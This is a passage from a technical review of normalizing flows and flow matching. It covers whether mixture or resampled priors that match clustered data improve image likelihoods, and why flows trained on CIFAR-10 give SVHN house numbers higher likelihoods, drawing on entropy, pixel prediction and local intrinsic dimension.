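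In *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning*, Feng, Lee and colleagues (2023) applied resampled priors to detecting unfamiliar objects. Their flow models the class scores that an object detector computes for each object it finds. They used these scores instead of raw images because flows often give high likelihoods to out-of-distribution images. The acceptance network learns a separate prior shape for each class. They also changed the training objective so that it rewards latent points for being informative about the object's class as well as for having a high likelihood.

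On a benchmark built from Pascal VOC photographs, the AUROC was 0.915 with one Gaussian, 0.919 with a mixture and 0.924 with an ordinary resampled prior. The class-specific resampled prior reached 0.919 with standard training and 0.946 with the new objective. A class-specific mixture with the same objective reached 0.934. On a second benchmark, based on MS-COCO, one Gaussian scored 0.924, the ordinary mixture and resampled priors both scored 0.925, and the full method scored 0.934. Changing only the shape of the prior therefore helped very little, and most of the gain appeared only when training also used the class labels.

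The extra computation was small enough for a flying inspection robot. Feng and colleagues estimate Z in advance, which slows startup but means each new object needs only one pass through the flow.

### When a symmetry reveals the clusters

In some problems, the shape of the distribution is known before sampling. Lattice field theory represents a quantum field by its values on a grid, and physicists compute the field's properties by drawing random configurations of these values according to a known formula for their relative probabilities. *Flow-based sampling for multimodal and extended-mode distributions in lattice field theory* (Hackett, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) studies a field whose configurations keep the same probability when every value switches sign. For some settings of the theory, the configurations form two clusters, one with a positive average value and the other its mirror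 image. By symmetry, the two have the same shape and weight. A related theory with complex values has a continuous symmetry, and its configurations form a ring.

Here too, the obstacle is the stretching required rather than topology in the strict sense. Hackett and colleagues recommend a prior that is easy to sample and has roughly the same shape as the target, and they report that such priors gave flows with the right clusters. A flow that started from one Gaussian and learned from its own samples, without training data, could fail differently. In one run with well-separated clusters, it found only one of them for a long period of training.

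Flows that covered both clusters put too little probability in the region between them, the opposite fault to a bridge. Hackett and colleagues use such a flow to propose configurations, then accept or reject each one by comparing its true density with the model's. When the flow proposes a configuration from the gap, the true density is far higher than the model's, so the sampler accepts it and then rejects nearly every later proposal for a long time. They conclude that these flows, despite their quality, were not useful as samplers on their own, but alternating them with a conventional sampling method solved the problem. The two-component flow that Kamoi and Kobayashi trained in the plane also put too little probability between clusters.

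### A mixture prior as an extra layer

Strictly speaking, a mixture prior does not change the topology of a flow. Papamakarios and colleagues describe how to construct a smooth invertible map S that turns a standard Gaussian into exactly the mixture. Sampling from the mixture and applying the flow's map g produces the same distribution as sampling from the Gaussian and applying S and then g. Every flow with a fixed mixture prior is therefore also a flow with a single-Gaussian prior and one extra layer that stays fixed during training. Every input has the same likelihood under both descriptions, though the split between the prior term and the volume term differs.

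The same is true of a resampled prior if its acceptance probability is smooth and never zero. Schölkopf and colleagues compute the acceptance probability with a sigmoid, which approaches zero without reaching it.

For two unit-variance components centred at −m and m on the first latent axis, S changes only the first coordinate. Its slope midway between the components is exp(m²/2), as in the one-dimensional example with two clusters. At m = 50 this is about 10⁵⁴³, but single-precision arithmetic cannot represent numbers much above 10³⁸. A mixture prior avoids computing the slope, because sampling requires only picking a component at random and drawing from it, and the density is a simple sum over the components. The mixture therefore supplies stretching that the trainable layers could not reach, without rounding errors. The lower bound that Salmona and colleagues prove still holds, but S now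 provides most of the stretching it requires.

The extra layer also fixes the number of gaps in the prior, which is an assumption about the data. If the data have fewer gaps, the trainable layers have to squeeze a gap shut or leave a component unused. Leaving one of two equally weighted components unused adds at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the negative log-likelihood of each training example, which is about 0.0003 bits per dimension for a small colour image. But half of the model's samples would then come from the unused component. Trainable weights could reduce that component's share, and assigning data to every component prevents the problem. Baruah did not test a prior with more components than clusters, so those experiments do not show how often the problem occurs.

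The components' weights matter as well as their number. Suppose two clusters hold 90% and 10% of the data, while the prior has two widely separated components that each hold 50%. The flow then has to split one component between the small cluster and the large one. If the clusters are 10 units apart and the map has Lipschitz constant 100, at least 1.4% of the probability falls in the gap between them. The minimum with a single Gaussian is 1.8%, so this mixture, which has the right number of components but the wrong weights, lowers it by less than a quarter.

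## Why a matched prior does not correct image likelihoods

Kamoi and Kobayashi tried mixture priors only on small subsets of CIFAR-10, so their results do not show whether a matched prior would stop a model of the full dataset from giving SVHN house numbers higher likelihoods than photographs. Josias and Brink (2024) tested this on four full image sets in *Multimodal base distributions in conditional flow matching generative models*. They used conditional flow matching, which trains the velocity field of a continuous flow directly instead of maximising likelihood.

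### One component per class

Their mixture prior has one Gaussian component per class, centred on the class's average image and weighted by the class's share of the training set. During training, the path to an image starts from a random point in its class's component. At test time the class is unknown, so the prior density comes from the whole mixture. The table gives the average likelihood of each test set in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihood.

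| Training set | Test set | One Gaussian | Class mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.42 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.32 | 2.41 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.11 | 2.20 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 3.83 | 3.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.87 | 3.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.75 | 2.29 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.15 | 1.73 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 4.68 | 5.13 |

The mixture lowered the likelihood of every test set by similar amounts, whether or not the set resembled the training data. In the models trained on CIFAR-10, the house numbers had a higher likelihood than the photographs by 1.10 bits per dimension with one Gaussian and 1.09 with the mixture. Over 3,072 coordinates, those gaps are about 2,340 and 2,320 nats.

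The mixture also made the generated images less varied. In the best CIFAR-10 models, the share of generated images that resembled real ones rose from 55% to 78%, but the share of real images that resembled a generated one fell from 24% to 4%.

This prior was arguably hardly a mixture at all. Josias and Brink gave the components a variance between 0.5 and 0.8, and they note that at a variance of 1 or more the mixture is close to a single Gaussian. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the distance between two average images can be at most √3072, or about 55, if one is all black and the other all white. That is at most 78 standard deviations. In 3,072 dimensions, two components have to be about 111 standard deviations apart before the midpoint between them is less likely than a typical sample. Averages of thousands of photographs are blurred and greyish, so the real distances must be much smaller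 than 78.

The experiment therefore does not rule out a prior with widely separated components. However, Kamoi and Kobayashi separated theirs by 400 standard deviations in the Glow trained on parts of two CIFAR-10 classes, and the improvement was still small.

### The same prior in both directions

The models trained on SVHN correctly assign higher likelihood to house numbers (2.11 bits per dimension) than to photographs of animals and vehicles (3.83). They use the same Gaussian prior as the models trained on those photographs, and both datasets have ten classes. If each class forms a cluster, the prior matches both datasets equally badly, yet only the models trained on animals and vehicles rank the two datasets incorrectly.

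The topological explanation could account for this asymmetry if house numbers happen to fall in the gaps between photographs but photographs do not fall in the gaps between house numbers. This is possible, but the explanation would then depend on where the gaps are rather than on their existence. The same coincidence would also have to hold for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the failure again occurs in only one direction.

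Nalisnick and colleagues found the same failure in PixelCNN, which has no Gaussian prior. PixelCNN can make the region between two clusters improbable by giving some pixel values a low probability, so it doesn't need a steep map. Topology mismatch could still add to the problem in flows, but something else must be able to cause it alone.

### The entropy of the images

In the table, each test set gets its highest likelihood from the model trained on it. But SVHN scores between 2.1 and 2.4 under both colour models with a single Gaussian prior, and CIFAR-10 scores between 3.4 and 3.9, so the score depends much more on the test images than on the training images.

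Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain this with a short calculation. Let q be the true density of the test images, Q their distribution, and m the density of the model. Adding and subtracting log q inside the average gives

E_Q[log m(x)] = E_Q[log q(x)] − E_Q[log q(x) − log m(x)]

The first average on the right is minus the entropy of the test images, −H(Q). The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model to the test distribution, which is never negative. Hence

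E_Q[log m(x)] = −H(Q) − KL(Q‖m)

The same holds for the training distribution P:

E_P[log m(x)] = −H(P) − KL(P‖m)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the lead of the unfamiliar images:

lead = [H(P) − H(Q)] − [KL(Q‖m) − KL(P‖m)]

Unfamiliar images have a higher average log-likelihood than training images whenever the entropy of the unfamiliar images is lower by more than the difference between the two divergences.

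Josias and Brink's figures show roughly how large these terms are if each model fits its own training distribution well, because its score there is then close to the entropy. On that assumption, photographs have 1.31 bits per dimension more entropy than house numbers, or about 2,790 nats. The CIFAR-10 model's divergence on house numbers is only 0.21 bits per dimension, or about 450 nats, so it gives house numbers an average log-likelihood about 2,340 nats higher than photographs. For the model trained on house numbers, the photographs' higher entropy and a divergence of about 870 nats both lower the photographs' log-likelihood, which ends up about 3,660 nats below that of house numbers, so the failure occurs only in the model trained on photographs.

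A higher average log-likelihood for house numbers does not guarantee that most individual house numbers have a higher likelihood than most photographs, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add a bound from Chebyshev's inequality. If the average log-likelihood of the unfamiliar images is higher than that of the training images by μ, and the variances of the two sets' log-likelihoods sum to σ², then a random unfamiliar image has a higher likelihood than a random training image with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ².

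The entropy term depends only on the images and the coordinates that describe them, so no prior can change it. A better prior could correct the ordering only by raising the divergence from about 450 nats to more than 2,790. This is possible in principle, since a perfect model would have an infinite divergence on house numbers if no photograph could be one. The calculation therefore explains why a small divergence leads to a wrong ordering, but not why the divergence is so small for a model trained without house numbers.

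It also suggests a remedy. Subtracting the log density r of a reference model, such as one trained on a broad collection of images, removes the entropy:

E_Q[log m(x) − log r(x)] = KL(Q‖r) − KL(Q‖m)

Other versions use an image compressor as the reference. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, tested such corrections on one set of flows. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the unfamiliar set, a compression-based correction raised the AUROC (0.5 is chance) from 0.063 to 0.835. With the sets swapped, it lowered the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.771. A ratio to a background model gave an AUROC of only about 0.30 in both directions. Removing the entropy therefore improves detection when entropy makes unfamiliar images look likely, but can worsen it when entropy happens to make them look unlikely.

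### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, offer a reason for the small divergence. On the way from an image to its latent point, a coupling layer leaves some pixels alone and changes each of the others by

y = (x + t) exp(s)

where a network computes t and s from the unchanged pixels. The volume term is the sum of the values of s, so training favours large ones. But a large s also magnifies y, and the Gaussian prior penalises large latent values. The layer can only afford a large s if x + t is close to zero, which means that −t has to be a good prediction of the hidden pixel.

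As a simplification, suppose that a single layer performs the whole transformation and that its prediction error for a pixel has standard deviation e. The best choice of s is then −log e. Halving e adds log 2 nats to the log-likelihood, so halving it for every pixel adds exactly one bit per dimension. By this estimate, the house numbers' lead of 1.10 bits per dimension means that their prediction errors are a little less than half as large as those for photographs.

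Predicting a pixel from its neighbours requires little knowledge of what a picture shows. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted −t for a RealNVP trained on ImageNet photographs. In the first layers, its values closely approximated the input, even when the input was a celebrity portrait. A small RealNVP trained on images of clothing likewise predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits. The values of s were especially large in patches of a single colour.

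Hiding whole regions does not fully prevent this. In another RealNVP, each layer changed the top or bottom half of the image using only the other half. The first layer predicted the bottom half of a digit badly, as expected, but the second and third layers made almost perfect predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer can use it.

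Josias and Brink's flows have no coupling layers, but they seem to rely on similar cues. Cutting CIFAR-10 test images into 4 or 16 patches and shuffling them lowered the likelihoods only slightly, although a standard measure of image quality changed a great deal. The class mixture did not help here either. On Fashion-MNIST, it gave single-colour images higher likelihoods than the one-Gaussian prior did.

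Kirichenko and colleagues changed which dataset got higher likelihoods without changing the prior, which is the best evidence against the prior as the main cause. They inserted a narrow bottleneck into the networks that compute s and t, so that these networks could no longer pass on fine detail. A RealNVP trained on Fashion-MNIST then assigned higher likelihoods to clothing than to MNIST digits. As the bottleneck narrowed, the likelihood of the digits fell while that of the clothing stayed the same. The effect was weaker in a model trained on CelebA faces, which still assigned slightly higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to the faces.

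Kirichenko and colleagues also trained flows to raise the likelihood of one image set and lower that of another, and the flows separated the two. The architecture can therefore represent the right ordering, but ordinary training does not produce it, and the training objective does not require it. For any finite training set, they show how to move probability from regions away from the training images onto any chosen unfamiliar images, at arbitrarily high density, without changing the likelihood of any training image. The likelihoods a flow assigns to images outside the training set therefore depend on what is easy to learn with its architecture.

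### Simple images in latent space

The mechanism in coupling layers does not apply directly to PixelCNN or residual flows. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) looked for a cause common to different architectures. They measured an image's complexity by its size when compressed with JPEG2000, and made CIFAR-10 images simpler by averaging blocks of pixels or more complex by adding noise. They ran these images through five kinds of flow trained on the originals.

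In all five flows, simpler images had a higher prior density. In the three whose volume term could vary, that term was also higher for simpler images, so both terms raised their log-likelihood. Keeping the volume term constant does not remove this effect, because the prior term alone can produce it. This fits Nalisnick and colleagues' finding that a constant-volume Glow still fails.

Osada and colleagues use the same effect to explain why the house-number images in SVHN have latent points about 55.4 from the origin, on the shell where photographs lie. They suggest that a flow tends to send unfamiliar images outside the shell, that simplicity pulls them inwards, and that the two effects happen to cancel for SVHN. Noisy images did land outside the shell, and heavily blurred ones landed inside it. But the outward tendency is an assumption for SVHN, because the experiment only shows where its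 images end up.

They argue that simple images will move towards the dense part of any prior that has one. If so, simple images would just have several dense regions to move towards under a mixture prior, instead of one. They did not test mixtures, but Josias and Brink's results are consistent with this prediction.

Treating complexity as a separate variable worked better than changing the likelihood. Osada and colleagues fitted a small Gaussian mixture to the training images' complexity and prior density, and flagged images with unusual combinations of the two. With a residual flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.935 for SVHN and 0.999 for CelebA. Adding complexity to the log-likelihood gave 0.941 for SVHN but only 0.528 for CelebA.

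*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) reports that autoregressive image generators, diffusion models and language models, like flows, assign higher likelihoods to simpler data. Language models, for example, assign high likelihoods to repetitive strings with little meaning. The bias appears even among images from the training distribution, so the wrong ordering of CIFAR-10 and SVHN may be one case of a more general tendency. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the bias in rectified flows, a recent type of model related to those that Josias and Brink trained.

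### High density with almost no probability

These accounts do not explain why flows trained on photographs assign such high likelihoods to house numbers yet do not generate any. Kamkari and colleagues explain this by an image's local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the image can vary while staying in a region of high density.

Their example is a three-dimensional model with two distant Gaussian components. The component for familiar data has standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller standard deviation ε in the third. The other component has only a tiny share δ of the probability, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. A Gaussian's peak density is inversely proportional to the product of its standard deviations, so the rare component has the higher peak when ε is smaller than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁷, its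 peak is ten times as high, although only one sample in a million comes from it.

The effect grows quickly with the number of dimensions. If the rare component is thin in k more directions than the common one, its peak is higher by about

k log(σ/ε) − log(1/δ) nats

With k = 1,000, σ/ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is about 2,290 nats, close to the log-likelihood lead of the house-number images. These values are only illustrative, but a model can give those images a lead of this size while assigning them almost no probability.

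The example also fits the one-sided pattern. A model can assign a high density to simple images without giving them much probability, because they vary in few directions. Assigning an equally high density to images that vary in more directions than the training data would give them a lot of probability, and the model would then generate them.

To test this, Kamkari and colleagues estimated the local dimension at an image by counting the directions in which a small step in latent space noticeably changes the image. They accepted an input only if both its likelihood and its local dimension were high.

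| Training set, unfamiliar set | Likelihood only | Likelihood and dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

The two-threshold AUROCs somewhat overstate performance, because they use the best pair of thresholds at each false-alarm rate, and finding that pair requires the unfamiliar images. But the improvement on SVHN is far too large for this to explain all of it, and it came from the same trained flow, with no change to the map or the prior.

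Poor fit still seems a possible cause, although Kamkari and colleagues reject it, partly because their flow assigned lower likelihoods to its own samples than to unfamiliar images. A narrow spike of density on images that never occur in the data is an error in the estimated density, of the kind Zhang and colleagues describe, but it hardly affects the samples because it holds so little probability. Zhang and colleagues' claim that the density is wrong therefore looks compatible with Kamkari and colleagues' account, which describes the shape of the error.

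A bridge between clusters could also be thin in many directions, and would then have a high density for the same reason. But the explanation does not depend on a bridge, because a flow with any prior could place such a spike inside a cluster, between clusters or far from all of them.

### Adding noise to the house numbers

If low entropy raises the likelihood of the house-number images in SVHN, adding random noise to them should lower it. Kim and Yoon tested this with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily as the noise on the SVHN images grew, and was close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

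The entropy of the noise explains where this turning point falls. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 2.6 grey levels, has an entropy of 3.40 bits per dimension. Adding independent noise to an image set gives it at least the entropy of the noise, and no model can score a set below its entropy. The noisy house numbers therefore score at least 3.40 bits per dimension under any model, whatever its prior. At a standard deviation of 0.0105, this limit passes 3.46, the score of the CIFAR-10 test photographs in Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow. Kim and Yoon's Theorem 3.1 is a sharper version of this argument that also counts the entropy of the original house numbers.

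Noise of this size changes most pixel values by only a few grey levels, but it raises the entropy of the house numbers by at least about 1.3 bits per dimension, which is roughly the whole entropy gap between them and the photographs. The experiment confirms that closing this gap is enough to reverse the ordering. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the original failure, because noise of this size would give the house numbers lower likelihoods than the photographs even under a perfect model of the photographs. Kim and Yoon point out that damage to the images' content does not by itself explain the reversal, because replacing images with a constant colour also destroys their content but makes the failure worse.

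A practical detector cannot add noise only to unfamiliar images, because it has yet to identify them. Kim and Yoon therefore used a network pretrained on ImageNet to compare each input with stored training images, and added more noise to inputs that resembled them less. With a residual flow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.0256 to 0.9915. Giving the flow only the noise worked slightly better, at 0.9942. The similarity score without the flow reached 0.9954.

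On this pair, the flow thus added no information beyond what the pretrained network provided. It can contribute when the similarity is less informative. For models trained on SVHN, Kim and Yoon simulated similarity scores with an AUROC of about 0.76, and combining them with the flow's likelihood raised this to about 0.82 for CIFAR-10. But the likelihood was already reliable for models trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10.

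### Likelihoods of features

Removing pixel detail before fitting the density is another way to stop it from dominating the likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues passed images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and fitted a RealNVP to the 1,792 features it computed for each image. When the RealNVP was trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.73, compared with less than 0.1 for flows trained on pixels. When it was trained on CelebA or SVHN, the AUROC was close to 1. Using features reduced the number of coordinates by less than half, so lower dimension alone is unlikely to explain the change.

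*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea with diffusion models, which can also compute likelihoods by following a continuous path to a Gaussian. When trained on CIFAR-10 pixels, the model gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10, as usual, but when trained on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier, it gave CIFAR-10 the higher likelihoods.

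This result is hard to reconcile with the topological explanation. Training a classifier pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart, and Ding and colleagues describe the feature spaces they use as clustered by meaning. Clusters should therefore be more distinct in feature space than in pixel space, and a single Gaussian should match them worse. If topology mismatch were the main cause of the failure, moving to features should make it worse, but the likelihoods became useful.

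How well likelihoods computed on image features detect unfamiliar images depends on the encoder that produces the features. Ding and colleagues trained on ImageNet features and averaged the AUROC over four unfamiliar image sets. The average was 0.952 with a vision transformer trained on labelled images and 0.932 with DINOv2, which learns without labels. It fell to between 0.82 and 0.83 with three convolutional classifiers, and to 0.638 with MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images. A simple comparison with the nearest training images scored 0.925 and 0.931 with the two best encoders, and it outperformed the likelihood with the convolutional classifiers. Much of the success therefore comes from the encoder, which has often been trained on millions of other images.

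Within one feature space, though, a more accurate density also improved detection. Ding and colleagues trained models of varying quality on DINOv2 features, and those with better likelihoods on held-out images from the training distribution were better at detecting unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues had shown that a better fit can sometimes make detection worse.

### How much a prior could still correct

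In Josias and Brink's one-Gaussian model of CIFAR-10, the log prior densities of nearly all test images, both photographs and house numbers, fall within a range of about 150 nats. The total log-likelihood of the house numbers is about 2,340 nats higher than that of the photographs, so the prior term can account for at most about 6% of the difference, and the volume term accounts for the rest.

A new prior could exceed this limit, because changing the prior also changes the map that training finds. Two components 400 standard deviations apart would lower the log-likelihood of an image mapped midway between them by 20,000 nats, far more than the house numbers' lead. But the penalty only applies to images that the map sends into the gap, and in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiments with photographs, the map placed the house numbers beside the components.

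A matched prior can lower the density in a real gap between clusters, which would affect inputs such as an image halfway between trousers and a sneaker. Even this effect may be overstated. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's control with one class of clothing, removing the gap accounted for at most about a third of the mixture prior's effect on handwritten digits. There is no direct evidence that house numbers lie in a gap between photographs. Testing this would require training a flow on all of CIFAR-10 with widely separated components and checking whether the house numbers' latent points fall between them.

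## The same mismatch in flow matching and diffusion models

Many newer image generators use flow matching or diffusion, neither of which maximises likelihood directly. Both still turn Gaussian noise into data with a continuous field that a network learns, so separate clusters cause the same difficulty. The field has to change steeply between clusters, and networks tend to smooth out steep changes.

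### Training a velocity field

Flow matching trains a continuous flow by regression. Josias and Brink used it for the class mixtures that left the house numbers' lead in likelihood unchanged. The prior is usually called the source in this setting. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a point x₀ from the source and a training example x₁, usually independently of each other.
2. Draw a random time t between 0 and 1 and compute xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, a point on the straight line from the noise to the example.
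3. Adjust the network v so that v(xₜ, t) comes closer, in squared error, to the direction x₁ − x₀.

To generate a sample, the computer draws a point from the source and follows the velocity v in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1.

Many lines pass through the same point at the same time in different directions, and the network receives only the point and the time as input. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) explains that its best prediction is therefore the average direction of all the lines through that point at that time. Following these averages turns any source exactly into the data distribution, whatever the pairing, provided the averages determine a unique path from each starting point. The paths are usually curved even though every training line is straight. *Better Source, Better Flow* (2026) attributes this to the averaging of conflicting directions.

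The trained model is still a continuous invertible map, so the lower bound on stretching applies. Two points that start close together on either side of a dividing line must end in different clusters, and only a difference between their velocities can separate them. If the velocities of any two points at the same time differ by at most Λ times the distance between them, that distance can grow by a factor of at most e^Λ between t = 0 and t = 1. Because the growth is exponential, the velocity can be far less steep than the map it produces.

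### Does the ideal velocity jump?

Sha (2025) argues in *On the continuity of flows* that the ideal velocity is discontinuous, not just steep. Sha's theorem concerns a Gaussian source and two equal Gaussian clusters whose centres are more than four standard deviations apart. According to the theorem, the ideal velocity jumps at the plane halfway between the clusters at every time between 0 and 1, and the jump grows without limit as t approaches 1. A continuous network could then never match the ideal velocity.

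The theorem is wrong, as the paper's own test case shows. The source has standard deviation 1, and the clusters have standard deviation 0.5 and centres at −3 and 3 on the horizontal axis. At time t, the points on their way to either cluster form a Gaussian centred at −3t or 3t, with variance s² = 0.25t² + (1 − t)² in each direction. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a point with horizontal coordinate x is heading for the right-hand cluster is

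1 / (1 + exp(−6tx/s²))

This is a logistic curve, which is smooth at every time. At t = 0.5 the exponent is −9.6x, so the probability rises from 10% to 90% over about 0.46 units. Sha's proof assumes that it goes from 0 to 1 as soon as a point crosses the plane, but at a distance of 0.01 it is only 52%. The horizontal part of the ideal velocity at t = 0.5 is

4.8 tanh(4.8x) − 1.2x

with a slope of about 22 at the dividing plane. The field is steep there, but it is continuous.

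The jump does not grow without limit in this example either. If each cluster had its own velocity field, the two fields would differ at the dividing plane by 9.6 at t = 0.5 but only 2.8 at t = 0.9, and the difference would vanish at t = 1. The jump does grow without limit if each cluster is a single point. With a Gaussian source, independent pairing and bounded data, the ideal velocity is smooth at every time before t = 1 because the remaining Gaussian noise blurs the boundary between clusters. If the clusters are strictly disconnected, the slope of this velocity becomes arbitrarily large as t approaches 1, which agrees with the theorem of Cornish and colleagues.

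A moderately steep field can separate Sha's clusters. Its slope at the midpoint peaks at about 41 and averages 17.3 over the whole path, so the total stretching there is e^17.3, or about 33 million. The increasing one-dimensional map between these distributions requires exactly this much stretching.

In practice, the computer follows the velocity in a limited number of steps. The simplest scheme, Euler's method, moves each point along its current velocity for a short time h, then recomputes the velocity. Near the midpoint, each step multiplies distances by 1 + h × slope. Even with the exact velocity field, five steps stretch distances there by a factor of only about 250, and 100 steps by only about 4 million. With five steps, the density at the midpoint, measured along the horizontal axis, is about 130,000 times the true density there, though still about 250 times lower than at the cluster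 centres. A bridge can therefore appear even if the network has learned the velocity perfectly.

Pairing each noise point with a nearby example changes when the steepness occurs. With ideal pairing along the horizontal axis, the lines never cross, and all the separation starts at t = 0. The slope at the midpoint is about 33 million then, but falls to about 10 by t = 0.1. The total stretching is the same as with independent pairing, so Sha is right to suspect that better pairing does not remove the difficulty.

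Sha also trained a network with four hidden layers of 128 units on the test case and found that it smoothed the velocity, with a jump about 64% smaller than the theoretical one. Part of this shortfall may come from using the theoretical jump as the reference. Sha's formula, with the cluster centres as the two destinations, gives a jump of 12 at t = 0.5, but the exact velocity changes by only 4.0 between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1. Even a perfect network measured over that distance would fall short by 66%. Networks may well smooth steep fields, but the 64% figure is not a reliable measure of how much.

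### Densities between clusters

Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows*, measured densities directly. They trained models to recover x from a noisy observation of x/2 + 0.7 sin(5x), where several separate values of x can fit the same observation. They compared flow matching with mixture density networks, which output the centres, widths and weights of a Gaussian mixture.

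Flow matching put too much density between solutions. Its overall fit approached that of the mixture network as the training set grew to 10,000 examples, but it still tended to produce these bridges. On a second problem, predicting the path of a system with a hidden parameter, flow matching had a negative log-likelihood of 691 with 50 training examples, compared with 86 for the mixture network. The two were similar with 10,000 examples.

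Guilhoto and colleagues attribute the bridges partly to topology, but the improvement with more data suggests that estimation error also contributes. A mixture density network has an advantage on such problems because it assumes that the answer consists of a few Gaussian-like clusters.

### Replacing the Gaussian source for photographs

Flow matching needs only samples from the source, not a formula for its density, so almost any distribution can replace the Gaussian. Lee, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Is There a Better Source Distribution than Gaussian?*, tested whether a source that resembles the data works better than a Gaussian for CIFAR-10. They paired noise and images within each training batch to keep the total squared distance between pairs small.

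They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. A pretrained image classifier turns generated and real images into features, and the FID is the distance between Gaussians fitted to the two sets of features.

| Source | FID |
|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 4.40 |
| Gaussian with fine detail weakly filtered | 4.20 |
| Gaussian with fine detail strongly filtered | 4.39 |
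| Fitted mixture, 1 component | 11.75 |
| Fitted mixture, 2 components | 12.49 |
| Fitted mixture, 10 components | 12.11 |
| Samples from a learned continuous flow | 17.18 |

Generated images got worse when the source distribution matched the data more closely. To find out why, Lee and colleagues simulated two-dimensional data with three clusters of unequal density. They trained one model for 200, 6,000 or 10,000 iterations and used its samples as the source for a second model. The longer they trained the first model, the more of the second model's samples missed the clusters.

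They identify two problems. An approximate source can leave out sparse clusters, so the examples in those clusters have no suitable noise points nearby. One of the three clusters was still missing from the source after 10,000 iterations. The paths also tangle when the source is too concentrated, because many noise points start close together and head in different directions. The velocity then has to change sharply over short distances, which makes it hard to learn.

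On CIFAR-10, fitting even a single Gaussian to the data raised the FID from 4.40 to 11.75, which was most of the increase seen with fitted sources. A single Gaussian has no separate components, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether matching the number of clusters helps. Missing clusters also seem unlikely to explain why the single Gaussian did worse. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so a Gaussian fitted to photographs is very narrow in many directions, and tangled paths may be the more important problem. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily identify the mechanism in high dimensions.

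Another of their experiments shows that a source close to the data need not be harmful. They gave each training image its own source, a cloud of noise vectors pointing roughly towards that image. A parameter κ controls how narrow the cloud is. The FID was 2.86 at κ = 1,500 and 1.98 at κ = 3,000. As κ goes to infinity, the FID falls to 0.74, but the model then only rescales stored training images. Even at the finite values, repeated samples from one cloud had similar structure but different details, so part of the low FID may come from staying close to individual training images. The method also requires storing the whole training set.

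A practical version with three clusters of images, each with its own cloud, had an FID of 4.15 at κ = 50 but 7.11 at κ = 1,500. In 3,072 dimensions, κ = 50 puts the centre of a cloud only about 0.9 standard deviations from the origin, while κ = 1,500 puts it about 23 away. So the slight improvement at κ = 50 came from clouds that overlapped almost completely, and strong separation made the images worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to tangled paths, because images within a cluster are still paired imperfectly with noise.

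They obtained a more consistent gain by training on the full Gaussian and changing the source only at generation time, discarding noise vectors that pointed in directions with little data. With independent pairing, this lowered the FID from 4.36 to 3.95 with 100 steps and from 34.74 to 28.99 with five. Restricting the source during training as well gave FIDs of 4.17 and 34.71. Their explanation is that the network learns a reliable velocity around each cluster when it is trained on noise from every direction, while few training lines pass near noise points that are far from the data or equally far from several clusters. Starting points near a dividing surface may therefore give poor results partly because the network had too few training examples there.

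### Sources that help

In robotics, the clusters often correspond to behaviours that people can label. A robot may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the average of the two routes leads into it. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to derive a trade-off for controllers that face such choices, between the generator's Lipschitz constant and the probability it places between valid actions.

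*MOSS* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows that an exact continuous flow divides the Gaussian source into zones, one for each behaviour, separated by boundaries of zero probability. Each zone has the same probability as its behaviour. Ma and colleagues recorded the starting noise of a trained flow in 939 successful trials of a navigation task with four routes. The average noise differed between routes in the expected order, but the zones overlapped heavily. New noise drawn around the average for each of the two outer routes produced the intended route in only 62% and 56% of trials.

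One remedy gives each behaviour its own Gaussian. The centres lie along the directions in which the behaviours' average actions differ. A separate network estimates how much the possible behaviours diverge at each moment, and the method moves the Gaussians apart when the behaviours diverge and together when they coincide. The velocity network never receives the behaviour's label, so the user can choose a behaviour only by choosing where the flow starts.

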